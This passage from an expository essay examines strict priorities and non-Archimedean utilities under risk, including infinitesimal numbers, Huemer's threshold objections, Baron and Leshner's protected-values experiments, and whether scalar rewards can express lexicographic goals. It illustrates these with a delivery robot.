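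### What the choice of ε leaves arbitrary

Replacing ε by 2ε or ε² does not change the ranking of any lotteries with real probabilities. Uncountably many choices of ε give the same ranking, so the claim that a delivery is worth exactly ε injuries gives no information about the designers' values. The vectors also represent the same preference, so the robot acts the same way with either representation.

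The choice of infinitesimal matters once probabilities can also be infinitesimal. Suppose an attempted delivery carries an injury risk of ε. If delivery has utility ε, the attempt has expected utility (1 − ε)ε − ε = −ε², so the robot stays idle. If delivery has utility 2ε, the expected utility is ε − 2ε², and the robot attempts the delivery. Designers who allow both infinitesimal utilities and infinitesimal probabilities therefore have to decide how large the utilities are relative to the probabilities.

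The advantage of hyperreal numbers over vectors is that they follow the rules of ordinary algebra. Multiplying a + εb by c + εd gives three terms, ac + ε(ad + bc) + ε²bd, and dividing 1 by 1 + ε gives the infinite series 1 − ε + ε² − …. A lexicographically ordered pair of real numbers can't represent these results because it holds only two coefficients.

### Priorities among hypotheses

Game theorists need infinitesimals mainly for probabilities. A player may have to decide what to believe after an opponent makes a move she thought had probability zero, but Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) handles such cases with ordered lists of probability distributions. The player has one utility function, and her list ranks hypotheses about the world.

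In lexicographic expected utility, by contrast, the person has one probability distribution and an ordered list of utilities that ranks the person's values. Blume and colleagues give Chipman's example of an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth.

The two kinds of priority can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the robot's first hypothesis is that an alley is empty, and its second is that a child is playing there. Taking the alley guarantees a delivery if it is empty and causes an injury if the child is there. Taking the street results in a delivery with probability 0.99 and never causes an injury.

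If the robot uses the second hypothesis only to break ties, it takes the alley, because under the first hypothesis the alley scores 1 and the street 0.99. No finite penalty for injury changes this. If avoiding injury has strict priority instead, the robot takes the street whenever there is any positive real probability that a child is in the alley.

In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) interprets a list of two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ as roughly the single distribution μ₀ + εμ₁, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. In one of his examples, two states are equally likely under μ₀, and the first is certain under μ₁. A bet that pays 1 in the first state is then worth ½ + ε, while the same bet on the second state is worth ½. But the second bet becomes better if its payment is raised to 1.01.

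Halpern proves that with finitely many states, the lists and the probabilities with infinitesimals can represent the same rankings of real-valued bets. With infinitely many states, probabilities with infinitesimals are strictly more general.

Hammond wants infinitesimal probabilities to belong to a field because compound lotteries require multiplying probabilities. Suppose outcome c has probability zero at the first stage of a lottery, and outcome b has probability zero at the second. These facts do not determine which outcome is more likely overall. If we instead give c an infinitesimal probability ε, and give b probability ε² if c does not occur, then b's overall probability is (1 − ε)ε², which is infinitely smaller than c's. Hammond keeps utilities real-valued.

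### Alexander's argument against real-valued rewards

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because an AGI could attempt tasks whose values real numbers cannot accurately measure.

Alexander's argument uses a relation "significantly less than". A real-valued function f accurately measures this relation if, for some fixed r > 0, x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r. Suppose there is an endless sequence of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song y that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. The values of f rise by at least r at each step, so they eventually exceed f(y), which contradicts y being more beautiful than every song in the sequence. No such f can therefore exist. Alexander offers the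 songs as a speculative example, but he shows that the strength of mathematical theories has this structure.

The proof is correct, but it does not rule out a real-valued utility. We can give the songs in the sequence the values ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, and give y the value 1. These numbers rank all the songs correctly and fail to measure them only because the gaps shrink below any fixed r. Alexander notes that any measurement respecting the order must show such diminishing returns. An agent choosing between songs with known values would still choose correctly. It could choose wrongly if errors in the reward were larger than the gaps, or if it had to choose between gambles, where the sizes of the gaps matter.

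Alexander uses an environment with two buttons to show that a large finite reward cannot adequately replace an infinite one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing otherwise. If we replace the infinite reward by 1,000,000, pressing red eventually earns more. After the 1,048,576th blue press, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the same number of red presses earns 1,048,576.

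Discounting makes the agent switch to red sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, it switches after only 1,024 blue presses, because the next blue reward is then worth about 34 and pressing red forever is worth 100.

The example works only if the run is long enough. If the run lasts fewer than a million presses and there is no discounting, one more blue reward outweighs everything the red button can add, so the finite reward produces the right behaviour. For longer runs, the reward could grow with the number of presses. Alexander replies that this hard-codes the correct actions and would quickly become intractable in complicated environments. This is a serious practical objection, but he does not prove that no suitable real-valued reward exists.

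The final step, from rewards to AGI, is weaker because an agent can attempt a task even if its reward does not measure success exactly. For example, a student can learn to compare infinite sets even if her teacher grades her with ordinary numbers. Alexander's proposition therefore shows that real-valued rewards misrepresent some values, but not that an agent trained with them must act badly.

Alexander proposes two remedies. One is preference-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from comparisons between actions or sequences of actions. The other is to take rewards from a different number system, for which he considers three candidates:

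- Formal Laurent series are sums of powers of ε, possibly infinitely many, but with only finitely many negative powers. A medical agent could receive −1/ε for a patient's death. But no series exceeds all of 1/ε, 1/ε², 1/ε³ and so on, so these rewards cannot represent every hierarchy of values.
- Hyperreal numbers avoid this limit, but Alexander warns that no one can concretely exhibit a free ultrafilter, although logicians have proved that they exist. In his view, this "severely limits (if not completely ruins)" their practical use as rewards.
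- Surreal numbers form an even larger system and do not require an ultrafilter. Alexander considers them the most promising, but hesitates to call them practical because they need sophisticated symbolic machinery.

The warning about ultrafilters matters little to designers with a few strict priorities. They only need polynomials in ε, which they can compare coefficient by coefficient.

### Computing with infinitesimals

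A computer can store a polynomial in ε as a list of coefficients. This list is the utility vector with added rules for multiplication and division, which let programmers run existing optimisation algorithms on the new numbers.

*A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2021) covers problems with linear constraints and linear or quadratic objectives. The objectives are multiplied by infinitesimal weights of decreasing size, and their sum is minimised with an interior point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the feasible region. Each step solves a system of linear equations, which requires division.

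Their numbers come from Alpha Theory, a version of nonstandard analysis with an infinite number α and its reciprocal η. For example, dividing −10α² + 16 + 42η² by 5α² + 7 gives exactly −2 + 6η².

Infinitesimal weights also remove the need to add the result for each objective as a constraint when optimizing the next. If the first objective is quadratic, such a constraint makes the next problem harder because it requires a different algorithm. Fiaschi and Cococcioni tested their method on four problems, which is little evidence of how well it would work on large ones.

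Other researchers use grossone, an infinite number that the mathematician Yaroslav Sergeyev introduced as the number of elements in the set of natural numbers. *The use of Grossone in Mathematical Programming and Operations Research* (2011) explains that a numeral in this system is a sum of powers of grossone, with ordinary numbers as coefficients and exponents. Sergeyev's proposed Infinity Computer calculates with these numerals directly.

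Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev applied grossone to lexicographic linear programs. According to *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022), the resulting algorithm, GrossSimplex, was tested on four examples with at most ten objectives. That paper uses ordinary arithmetic for its own problem, without infinitesimals or additional constraints. It optimises the objectives in order and, after each one, keeps only the variables that can change without making that objective worse.

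Researchers disagree about whether grossone is new. *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing* (2018) claims that nonstandard analysis is purely symbolic and that a calculator cannot handle its infinite numbers. *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis* (2018) also argues that grossone is separate from nonstandard analysis. On the other side, *The Mathematical Intelligencer flunks the Olympics* (2016) compares grossone with older systems, including the hyperreals, and raises algorithmic problems for any computer implementation.

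Fiaschi and Cococcioni use a nonstandard model for numerical optimisation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nonstandard analysis cannot be numerical. The dispute matters little in practice for a finite list of priorities, because the calculations use only the coefficients.

Some applications do not need infinite numbers. *The Olympic Medals Ranks, lexicographic ordering and numerical infinities* (2015) uses them to rank countries by their medals, but medal counts are whole numbers, so large enough finite weights give the same ranking. The only advantage of infinite weights is that we can choose them without knowing the maximum medal count.

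Storing the coefficients separately prevents the lower criteria from being lost to rounding when added to a heavily weighted one, but rounding can still break a tie on the highest criterion. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out about 0.00000000000000006 higher than 0.3. Suppose two actions carry the same injury risk, but the robot calculates the first as 0.1 + 0.2 and the second as 0.3. It would choose the second action even if only the first could lead to a delivery. The designers would again have to set a tolerance below which differences in risk don't count.

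## Deciding whether a priority should stay strict under risk

The main drawback of keeping a priority strict under risk is that lower-priority values may never affect a choice. These values only break ties, and exact ties almost never occur if every action changes the probability of the worst outcome.

### When even idling carries some risk

So far, the idle robot has never injured anyone. In a real building, people can trip over it. Suppose its designers estimate these risks:

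| Action | Injuries per million runs | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Stand against the wall | 1 | 0 |
| Stand in the corridor | 2 | 0 |
| Take the long way | 5 | 0.90 |
| Take the side entrance | 5.01 | 0.99 |

Under the strict priority, the robot goes to the wall and stays there unless the corridor fills up and standing becomes riskier than driving. The chance of delivery doesn't affect whether it stays or moves, so the designers could delete that criterion without changing what the robot does.

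The robot's choices also depend on differences too small to measure in practice. If it has to pick one of the two routes, it takes the long way, giving up nine percentage points of delivery probability to prevent one injury in 100 million runs. If the designers estimate the risks by simulating ten million runs on each route, they will see about 50 injuries on each, give or take seven, so which route looks safer will be almost random. They would need about 100 billion runs per route to make the standard error of the estimated difference as small as the difference itself.

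Exact ties still occur when the setup guarantees that two actions carry the same risk. If two parcels have the same size and weight and go to the same door, the robot can choose the more urgent one without changing the risk. Designers who want deliveries to affect the choice more often have to loosen the priority, for example by rounding the risks or ignoring small ones.

A very large finite penalty causes a milder version of the same problem. If one injury counts as much as a billion deliveries, a five-in-a-million risk of injury counts as much as 5,000 deliveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how improbable but enormous stakes can dominate decisions, and treats this as a problem for both consequentialists and non-consequentialists. Designers can lower a finite penalty, though, which they can't do with a strict priority.

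### The argument from crossing the street

Some people say they would never trade a life for money. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe a common reply. Would such a person refuse to cross the street to collect $1,000 she had just won? Crossing adds a small risk of death, and if staying alive had strict priority over money, no sum could make up for that risk. Nearly everyone would cross, so for nearly everyone $1,000 outweighs a small enough risk of death, much as the continuity axiom requires.

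This is good evidence that the people who cross don't have a strict priority, or don't act on it. It is much weaker evidence that everyone's preferences ought to be continuous. A person who stays on her side of the street can still have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence, and the fact that other people cross does not show that she is mistaken. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith finds it far from obvious that continuity is required, since many people think one should never risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities.

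Baron and Leshner also argue from repeated decisions. If each use of a policy carries a 10% chance of losing a species, then about 10% of the uses will result in a loss. Anyone who thinks no benefit can make up for the certain loss of a species should therefore reject the policy. So a person who accepts small risks has reason to doubt that her priority is strict even for certain losses.

They note one exception, since the value of the benefits may have an upper limit. The certain loss of a species could then be worse than forgoing any amount of benefit, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh a small chance of that loss. Some philosophers have used this exception to defend absolute priorities.

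### Russell's comparison of the axioms

In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) argues that the Archimedean axiom has weaker support than independence, even in a strengthened form. He suggests that the axiom may be only a convenient simplification.

He motivates independence with an example from Savage. A businessman wonders whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing the result. Russell's stronger axiom extends this reasoning from finitely many possibilities to an infinite sequence. Under this axiom, one lottery is better than another overall if it is at least as good in every case and better in some case with positive probability.

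The stronger axiom rules out unbounded real-valued utilities, which ordinary independence allows. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if this happens on the n-th toss. If her utility is the amount of money, each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, so the game is better than any prize it can pay. If every prize is replaced with a ticket for a new game, the result is better in every case, so by the stronger axiom the new lottery is better than the original game. But a lottery that always pays a ticket for the game is equivalent to the game, so the game would be better than itself, which is a contradiction.

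The stronger axiom still allows strict priorities. Russell proves that a complete and transitive ranking of such lotteries satisfies it exactly when a list of bounded utilities, compared in order, represents the ranking. The list may be infinitely long, but it must have a first entry. The robot's utilities meet this condition. The chain x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, where each outcome is infinitely better than the one before, does not, because a lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ would again be better than all of its prizes.

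Russell mostly cites others for the claim that the case for the Archimedean axiom is weak, and his paper focuses on what follows without it. His comparison is still a fair reply to anyone who treats continuity as being as secure as independence. But it does not restore the deliveries. Designers can deny that rationality requires continuity and still choose continuous preferences because they want the lower-priority value to count.

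### Absolute prohibitions and probability thresholds

Moral philosophers face the same choice when they ask how an absolute prohibition applies under risk. A simple model gives the forbidden outcome a utility of minus infinity. Martin Smith's counterexample is a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the model ranks the three drugs as equally bad. Vectors of utilities solve this problem because the third drug's vector has the highest first entry.

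Vectors do not help with his other example, in which a friend has a headache and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone. If avoiding deaths has strict priority over relieving headaches, and staying at home carries no such risk, the drive is wrong no matter how many headaches it would cure.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this a standard objection to absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. If killing him is absolutely wrong when the threat is unintentional, how sure must a rescuer be that it is intentional before shooting?

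In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the objection to every theory with a strict priority and considers three answers. The first is zero tolerance, where the prohibition applies at any positive probability of a violation. This forbids almost everything, because almost any action has some chance of, for example, breaking a forgotten promise. The second is maximal tolerance, where the prohibition applies only when the violation is certain. Since hardly anything is certain, this forbids almost nothing. The third is a threshold probability t. Good enough consequences can justify a risk below t, but nothing can justify a risk above it.

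A threshold seems to fit the robot well, since it would keep the robot from standing against the wall all day and from driving through crowds. But any particular threshold is hard to justify. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be perfectly acceptable when a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. Thresholds also have a problem with repeated risks.

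### How permitted risks add up

Suppose the robot may weigh injury against delivery as long as a run's injury risk is below 1%, and must refuse any run with a higher risk. Each of two urgent deliveries has an independent risk of 0.8%, so the rule permits both. The probability of at least one injury is

1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.59%,

which is above the threshold. If the robot treats the two deliveries as a single job, the rule forbids it. After 100 such runs the probability of at least one injury is about 55%, and after 1,000 it is about 99.97%.

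Huemer's objection relies on a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude cases where each act is appropriate only without the other. For example, a bomb technician may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, although cutting both sets it off. This does not violate the principle, because cutting the red wire is inappropriate if she also cuts the blue one.

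If "appropriate" means "better than not doing it", the principle follows from transitivity. Doing A is better whether or not one does B, and the same holds for B. So doing both is better than doing only A or only B, and doing only B is better than doing neither. By transitivity, doing both is also better than doing neither, so it is the best of the four plans. A transitive ranking of whole plans therefore cannot produce a threshold that assesses each action separately and then forbids the pair.

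A threshold can also make two acts wrong separately but right together when the strict priority is for producing something good. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who thinks that a new artistic masterpiece outweighs any number of small improvements to poor people's lives. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance slightly below t of producing a masterpiece. Either gift alone would be a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together have a chance above t of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should make both.

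One response is to apply the threshold to the total risk of everything the agent does. If the robot makes 10,000 runs in its lifetime and the total risk may not exceed 1%, each run can carry a risk of about one in a million. Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal trials. A court that convicted only people whose chance of innocence was below one in 10,000 could still expect to punish up to 100 innocent people in a million convictions, and it would exceed a total threshold of 10% long before then.

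It is also unclear whose risks belong in the total. If other people's risks count, a jury today needs stronger evidence because of what other juries did last year. If they don't, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty where another juror needs 95%. Likewise, if each robot has its own limit, the robot's owner could double the permitted risk by buying a second one. This problem is less serious for machines than for courts because designers can decide in advance which machines share a limit, although they cannot derive that decision from the strict priority itself.

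Another response sets a limit on the risk to each individual. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each saving many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10%, the rule forbids the shot but permits destroying the city, because each civilian in the ten cities has exactly a 10% chance of dying.

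Huemer proposes giving up strictness and using a finite penalty proportional to the probability of a violation. This avoids all these problems, and the penalty can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. Defenders of absolute priorities have tried to get similar results without accepting that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

### Bounding the value of small benefits

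Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory. Martin Smith explains the idea with an example in which each additional headache counts for less than the one before. One headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on. The total never reaches −2, however many headaches there are. If a death has a utility of −2 or lower, no number of headaches is as bad as a death, even though every utility is finite.

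This is the same squashing construction used earlier to score sure outcomes, but its distortion of the agent's attitude to gambles now sets the threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose the total disutility of headaches can never exceed L and a death has disutility D. A probability p of causing a death then has expected disutility pD. If p is L/D or more, preventing headaches never justifies the risk, however many there are. If p is lower, preventing enough headaches does. With L = 2 and D = 2,000,000, the threshold is one in a million.

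The threshold therefore follows from the utilities, and the designers don't have to add it as a separate rule. Expected utility also ranks whole plans, so it never permits each of two actions on its own and then forbids doing both. Because the preferences also satisfy continuity, the priority is strict only when outcomes are certain.

As Smith points out, different people's wellbeing has to count differently in this model. In his example, the twentieth headache counts about one half-millionth as much as the first, although it is equally painful. A slower decline would be less extreme, but additional headaches must still count for less and less if their total is to stay bounded.

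### Ignoring very small probabilities

Smith prefers to keep the vectors and ignore tiny risks, an idea he takes from Lee-Stronach. His rule drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then compares the vectors of expected utilities. The priority stays strict under certainty. But with a threshold of 0.00000002, the possible death on the way to the pharmacy drops out, and the drive becomes permissible because it relieves a headache.

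The rule's result depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose a person picks a painkiller for a friend from a pile of 100 million identical pills, one of which is poisoned. (Smith writes ten million, but his probabilities fit a pile of 100 million.) The chance of picking the poisoned pill is 0.00000001, so the rule ignores it. But every other pill has the same chance of being picked, so if we list the outcomes pill by pill, they all fall below the threshold and no probability remains to rescale. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring small probabilities partly because the result always depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

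Smith's remedy is to measure risk by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Picking the poisoned pill is no more abnormal than picking any other, so a decision-maker cannot ignore that risk. A fatal accident on a careful drive would be more abnormal because something would have to go wrong, so she may be able to ignore the risk of one. This fits many people's intuitions about the two cases, but the robot's designers would need to measure abnormality as well as estimate probability.

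Ignoring small probabilities also does not stop risks from adding up. If the robot ignores any injury risk below one in a million and makes a million runs, each with a 0.9 in a million risk of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury is about 59%.

### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that most decision theorists accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In his example, a man has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

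Let p be the probability that he promised. Painting reaches a value of at least 20 with probability p, because only keeping a promise is worth that much, and the game does so with probability 1 − p. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every other level. Painting therefore dominates exactly when p is at least one half, and then he should not go to the game.

This answers the charge that any threshold is arbitrary, but only in cases like this one, where the safe option has a chance of being infinitely good. If idling safely is instead worth 0 to the robot and a delivery is worth 1, idling never reaches 1, while an attempt does whenever nobody gets hurt. Idling then dominates only if an attempt is certain to injure someone, so the designers get no useful threshold. Tarsney also calls his treatment of accumulating risks intuitively imperfect.

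The same difficulties appear in debates about the precautionary principle, which asks people to guard against catastrophes even when the evidence is uncertain. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that giving catastrophes strict priority permits cyclic choices, leads to paralysis, or lets the smallest possible difference in value have extreme implications. The robot at the wall is an example of paralysis, and comparing robot plans with a fixed tolerance showed how cycles can arise.

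### Whether people's absolute values are strict

Baron and Leshner tested whether people who declare an absolute value stick to it when the harm is small or improbable. They call a value protected if a person says that no benefit could justify acting against it. In interviews with 50 students, 57% of the answers about 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, expressed protected values.

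In one online experiment, 49 participants imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache in one of every million people who ate the wheat to the extinction of several species. The benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each of 12 pairs of harm and benefit, participants rated the wheat at 16 combinations of probabilities. They then said whether the wheat was acceptable if the risk was low enough, or only if there was no harm. Baron and Leshner counted "only if there was no harm" as a protected value, along with the few answers that rejected the wheat even without harm.

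The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

Participants with protected values were much stricter, but many of them accepted a small enough risk. They also cared about the benefit, which should make no difference if the value came strictly first. At the lowest risk, their approval fell from 43.0% to 13.4% when the probability of the benefit fell from 100% to 10%. The kind of benefit also affected whether participants declared a protected value. They did so in 30% of cases when the benefit was higher profits for farmers, but in 19% when it was less malnutrition.

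Baron and Leshner tested whether people accept tiny risks to protected values simply because they treat a probability such as one in ten million as zero. Their experiment had 52 participants and covered ten issues, such as the extinction of an animal species or the loss of a painting. It varied both the probability of harm, from one in ten million to one in ten, and the number of times the harm would happen (1, 5, 25 or 125). Participants with protected values accepted the action more than half of the time when the risk was one in ten million of a single instance. They accepted it less often when the harm would happen more times, and this effect did not differ significantly from the effect for values that people did not protect. Rounding small probabilities to zero cannot easily explain why the amount of harm mattered.

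These results are fairly strong evidence against taking declared absolute values literally, but the experiments have limits. The samples were small, most participants were students, and the choices were hypothetical. The software also did not let participants rate a worse option above a better one, so careless variation in their answers could only look like sensitivity to risk. And in the wheat experiment, participants with protected values withheld approval in 57% of cases even when the risk was lowest and the benefit was certain, so some of them may really have had a strict priority.

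The declarations were easy to change, and Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held." In an experiment with 63 people, some participants had to think of a benefit that would justify the action for half of the items. On those items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34%. On the other items, it stayed about the same, at 46% before and 47% after. In the experiment on amounts, participants accepted 36% of the actions that violated their protected values if they rated the actions first, but 18% if they declared their values first.

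### What a refusal to trade cannot show

Economists who value a forest or a species often ask people how much they would pay to preserve it. Some refuse to name a sum or say that no amount of money would compensate them for its loss. If researchers record even one such answer as infinite, the average becomes infinite whatever everyone else says. They call these answers protest responses and try to avoid them, for example by asking whether a person would accept a particular sum.

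Someone who turns down $1,000 and then $1 million in a survey may still have a finite price above $1 million, so no finite series of refusals can establish that her priority is strict. Accepting a single offer is enough to show that it is not strict, as long as she understood the question and meant her answer.

People also refuse trade-offs for reasons other than an infinite exchange rate. They may object to putting a price on nature or be bargaining. When Baron and Leshner gave 50 people a choice of reasons, in 28% of cases participants called an action unacceptable as a general rule but open to exceptions. In a survey with only two options, many of those answers could look like absolute refusals.

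Many protected values are about a person's own actions rather than outcomes. Earlier studies that Baron and Leshner cite found that people with a protected value for forests would not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase had no effect on any forest. The experiment with 63 people included a question about a vaccine that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill some others. Someone who gives children's lives strict priority should accept up to 999 deaths from the vaccine. Across eight questions of this kind, the most harm people would accept was, on average, about 40% to 50% of the harm prevented, and people with more protected values tended to set lower limits.

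A robot that copied these values would have a different priority from the one its designers gave it. The designers' robot minimises the probability that anyone gets injured, so it would push one person over to stop a shelf from falling on two if that made injury less likely overall. A robot that followed the rule "never injure anyone yourself" would let the shelf fall. The designers have to decide which priority they want before they decide how strict it should be.

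## Judging claims about what scalar reward can express

Suppose the designers give strict priority to avoiding injury and want to train the robot by reinforcement learning. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, a scalar reward is enough, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of that reward.

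Nobody can prove or refute the reward hypothesis without first specifying what a goal is and when a reward captures it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues define both and then work out which goals satisfy the hypothesis.

### Goals as preferences over histories

A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over all probability distributions over histories. Designers therefore have to state their preferences before they know anything about the environment, including preferences over distributions that the real environment could never produce.

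The environment matters only when we compare policies, because it determines how likely each history is under a given policy. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its distribution over histories is always at least as good as the other's.

The reward r(t) can depend only on the latest transition t, which makes it a Markov reward. The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may also depend on the transition. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ = 1 gives an undiscounted total, and setting γ = 0 at certain transitions divides the agent's experience into separate episodes.

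If a reward could depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would be enough. They guarantee a utility u for histories, and the reward for a transition can be the amount by which it raises u. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But an agent would need to remember its whole past to calculate them, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom that guarantees a Markov reward.

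### Temporal γ-indifference

Let t·A be the lottery in which the transition t happens first and the lottery A follows. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for all lotteries A and B and every transition t, with γ short for γ(t),

1/(1 + γ) · (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ) · (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) · A.

Putting t before both A and B therefore multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. For example, suppose that γ = 1 and a fair coin determines whether the agent gets A or B, with t happening first in only one of the two cases. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care whether t comes before A or before B.

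The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount function γ such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every transition t and history h.

A robot's goal of delivering exactly one parcel violates the fifth axiom. Let t be a delivery, A one further delivery and B no further delivery. The left side of the axiom then gives two deliveries or none, so the robot always fails, while the right side gives exactly one, so it always succeeds. No value of γ makes these equally good. The designers can fix this by including the number of past deliveries in what the robot observes. A reward of 1 for the first delivery and −1 for the second then works.

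*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* starts from a weaker condition called memorylessness, under which putting the same event before two lotteries does not change their order. Memorylessness also gives each event a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows, but the multiplier can exceed 1, which temporal γ-indifference rules out.

People often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as the Allais paradox shows. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it. This defence is fair, but it limits the theorem to people who can state their goals consistently.

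### Why memory cannot repair a strict priority

The robot's strict priority can satisfy the fifth axiom. Give each injury the vector (−1, 0), each delivery (0, 1) and every other transition (0, 0), and add these vectors up over time with a constant discount factor γ. Both sides of the axiom then have the same utility vector,

(r(t) + γu(A) + γu(B)) / (1 + γ),

so they are equally good. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold as well, and only continuity fails.

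Adding a counter made it possible to write a reward for the robot that should deliver exactly one parcel, but no amount of memory lets a scalar reward express a strict priority. Even a reward that depends on the complete history adds up to a real-valued utility, and no such utility can represent a ranking that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity.

A preference can satisfy continuity and still not be expressible as a scalar reward. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's alternative to a strict priority under risk was to limit the total value of small benefits, which satisfies continuity but can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose each delivery is worth half as much as the one before. A reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of ½ for each delivery give the right totals, 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on. But the discount factor also applies to any injury that comes later, so after ten deliveries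 an injury with a penalty of 1,000 would lower the total by less than 1. Preventing this would require a γ of ½ for later deliveries and 1 for later injuries, but the axiom allows only one value per transition. A counter would again be enough to solve the problem.

Bowling and colleagues also recommend adding memory for an agent that maximises its expected return minus a penalty on the variance. In their example, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, which it can do only if it remembers what it received.

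With this memory, some scalar reward makes the desired policy optimal. But no scalar reward reproduces the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. Then a certain return of 1 is better than a certain return of 0. Mixing each half and half with a return of 0 reverses the order, because the first becomes a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, which scores ½ − ¾ = −¼, while the second still scores 0.

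### A two-entry reward for sequences of events

Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's approach to sequences of events. They combine the assumptions of their two-entry theorem, including the Safety First axiom that rules out continuity, with memorylessness. In their version, an event can also make everything after it irrelevant, as when it ends the run. The preferences satisfy these assumptions if and only if a two-entry utility represents them, compared in order, with the following form. Ending safely has utility (0, 0) and ending unsafely has utility (−1, 0). If an event e does not end the run and τ is what follows, then

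u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

When τ is a lottery, u₁(τ) is minus the probability of an unsafe ending, and 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability of a safe one. The first entry of the utility therefore passes backwards through the run unchanged. In the second entry, the reward for e is weighted by the probability of a safe ending.

For example, suppose the robot delivers a parcel, for a reward of 1, and then drives home with a 10% chance of injuring someone. The drive home has utility (−0.1, 0). The whole run has utility (−0.1, 0.9), because the delivery loses its value whenever an injury follows. A run with twenty deliveries and then an injury is just as bad as one with an injury alone.

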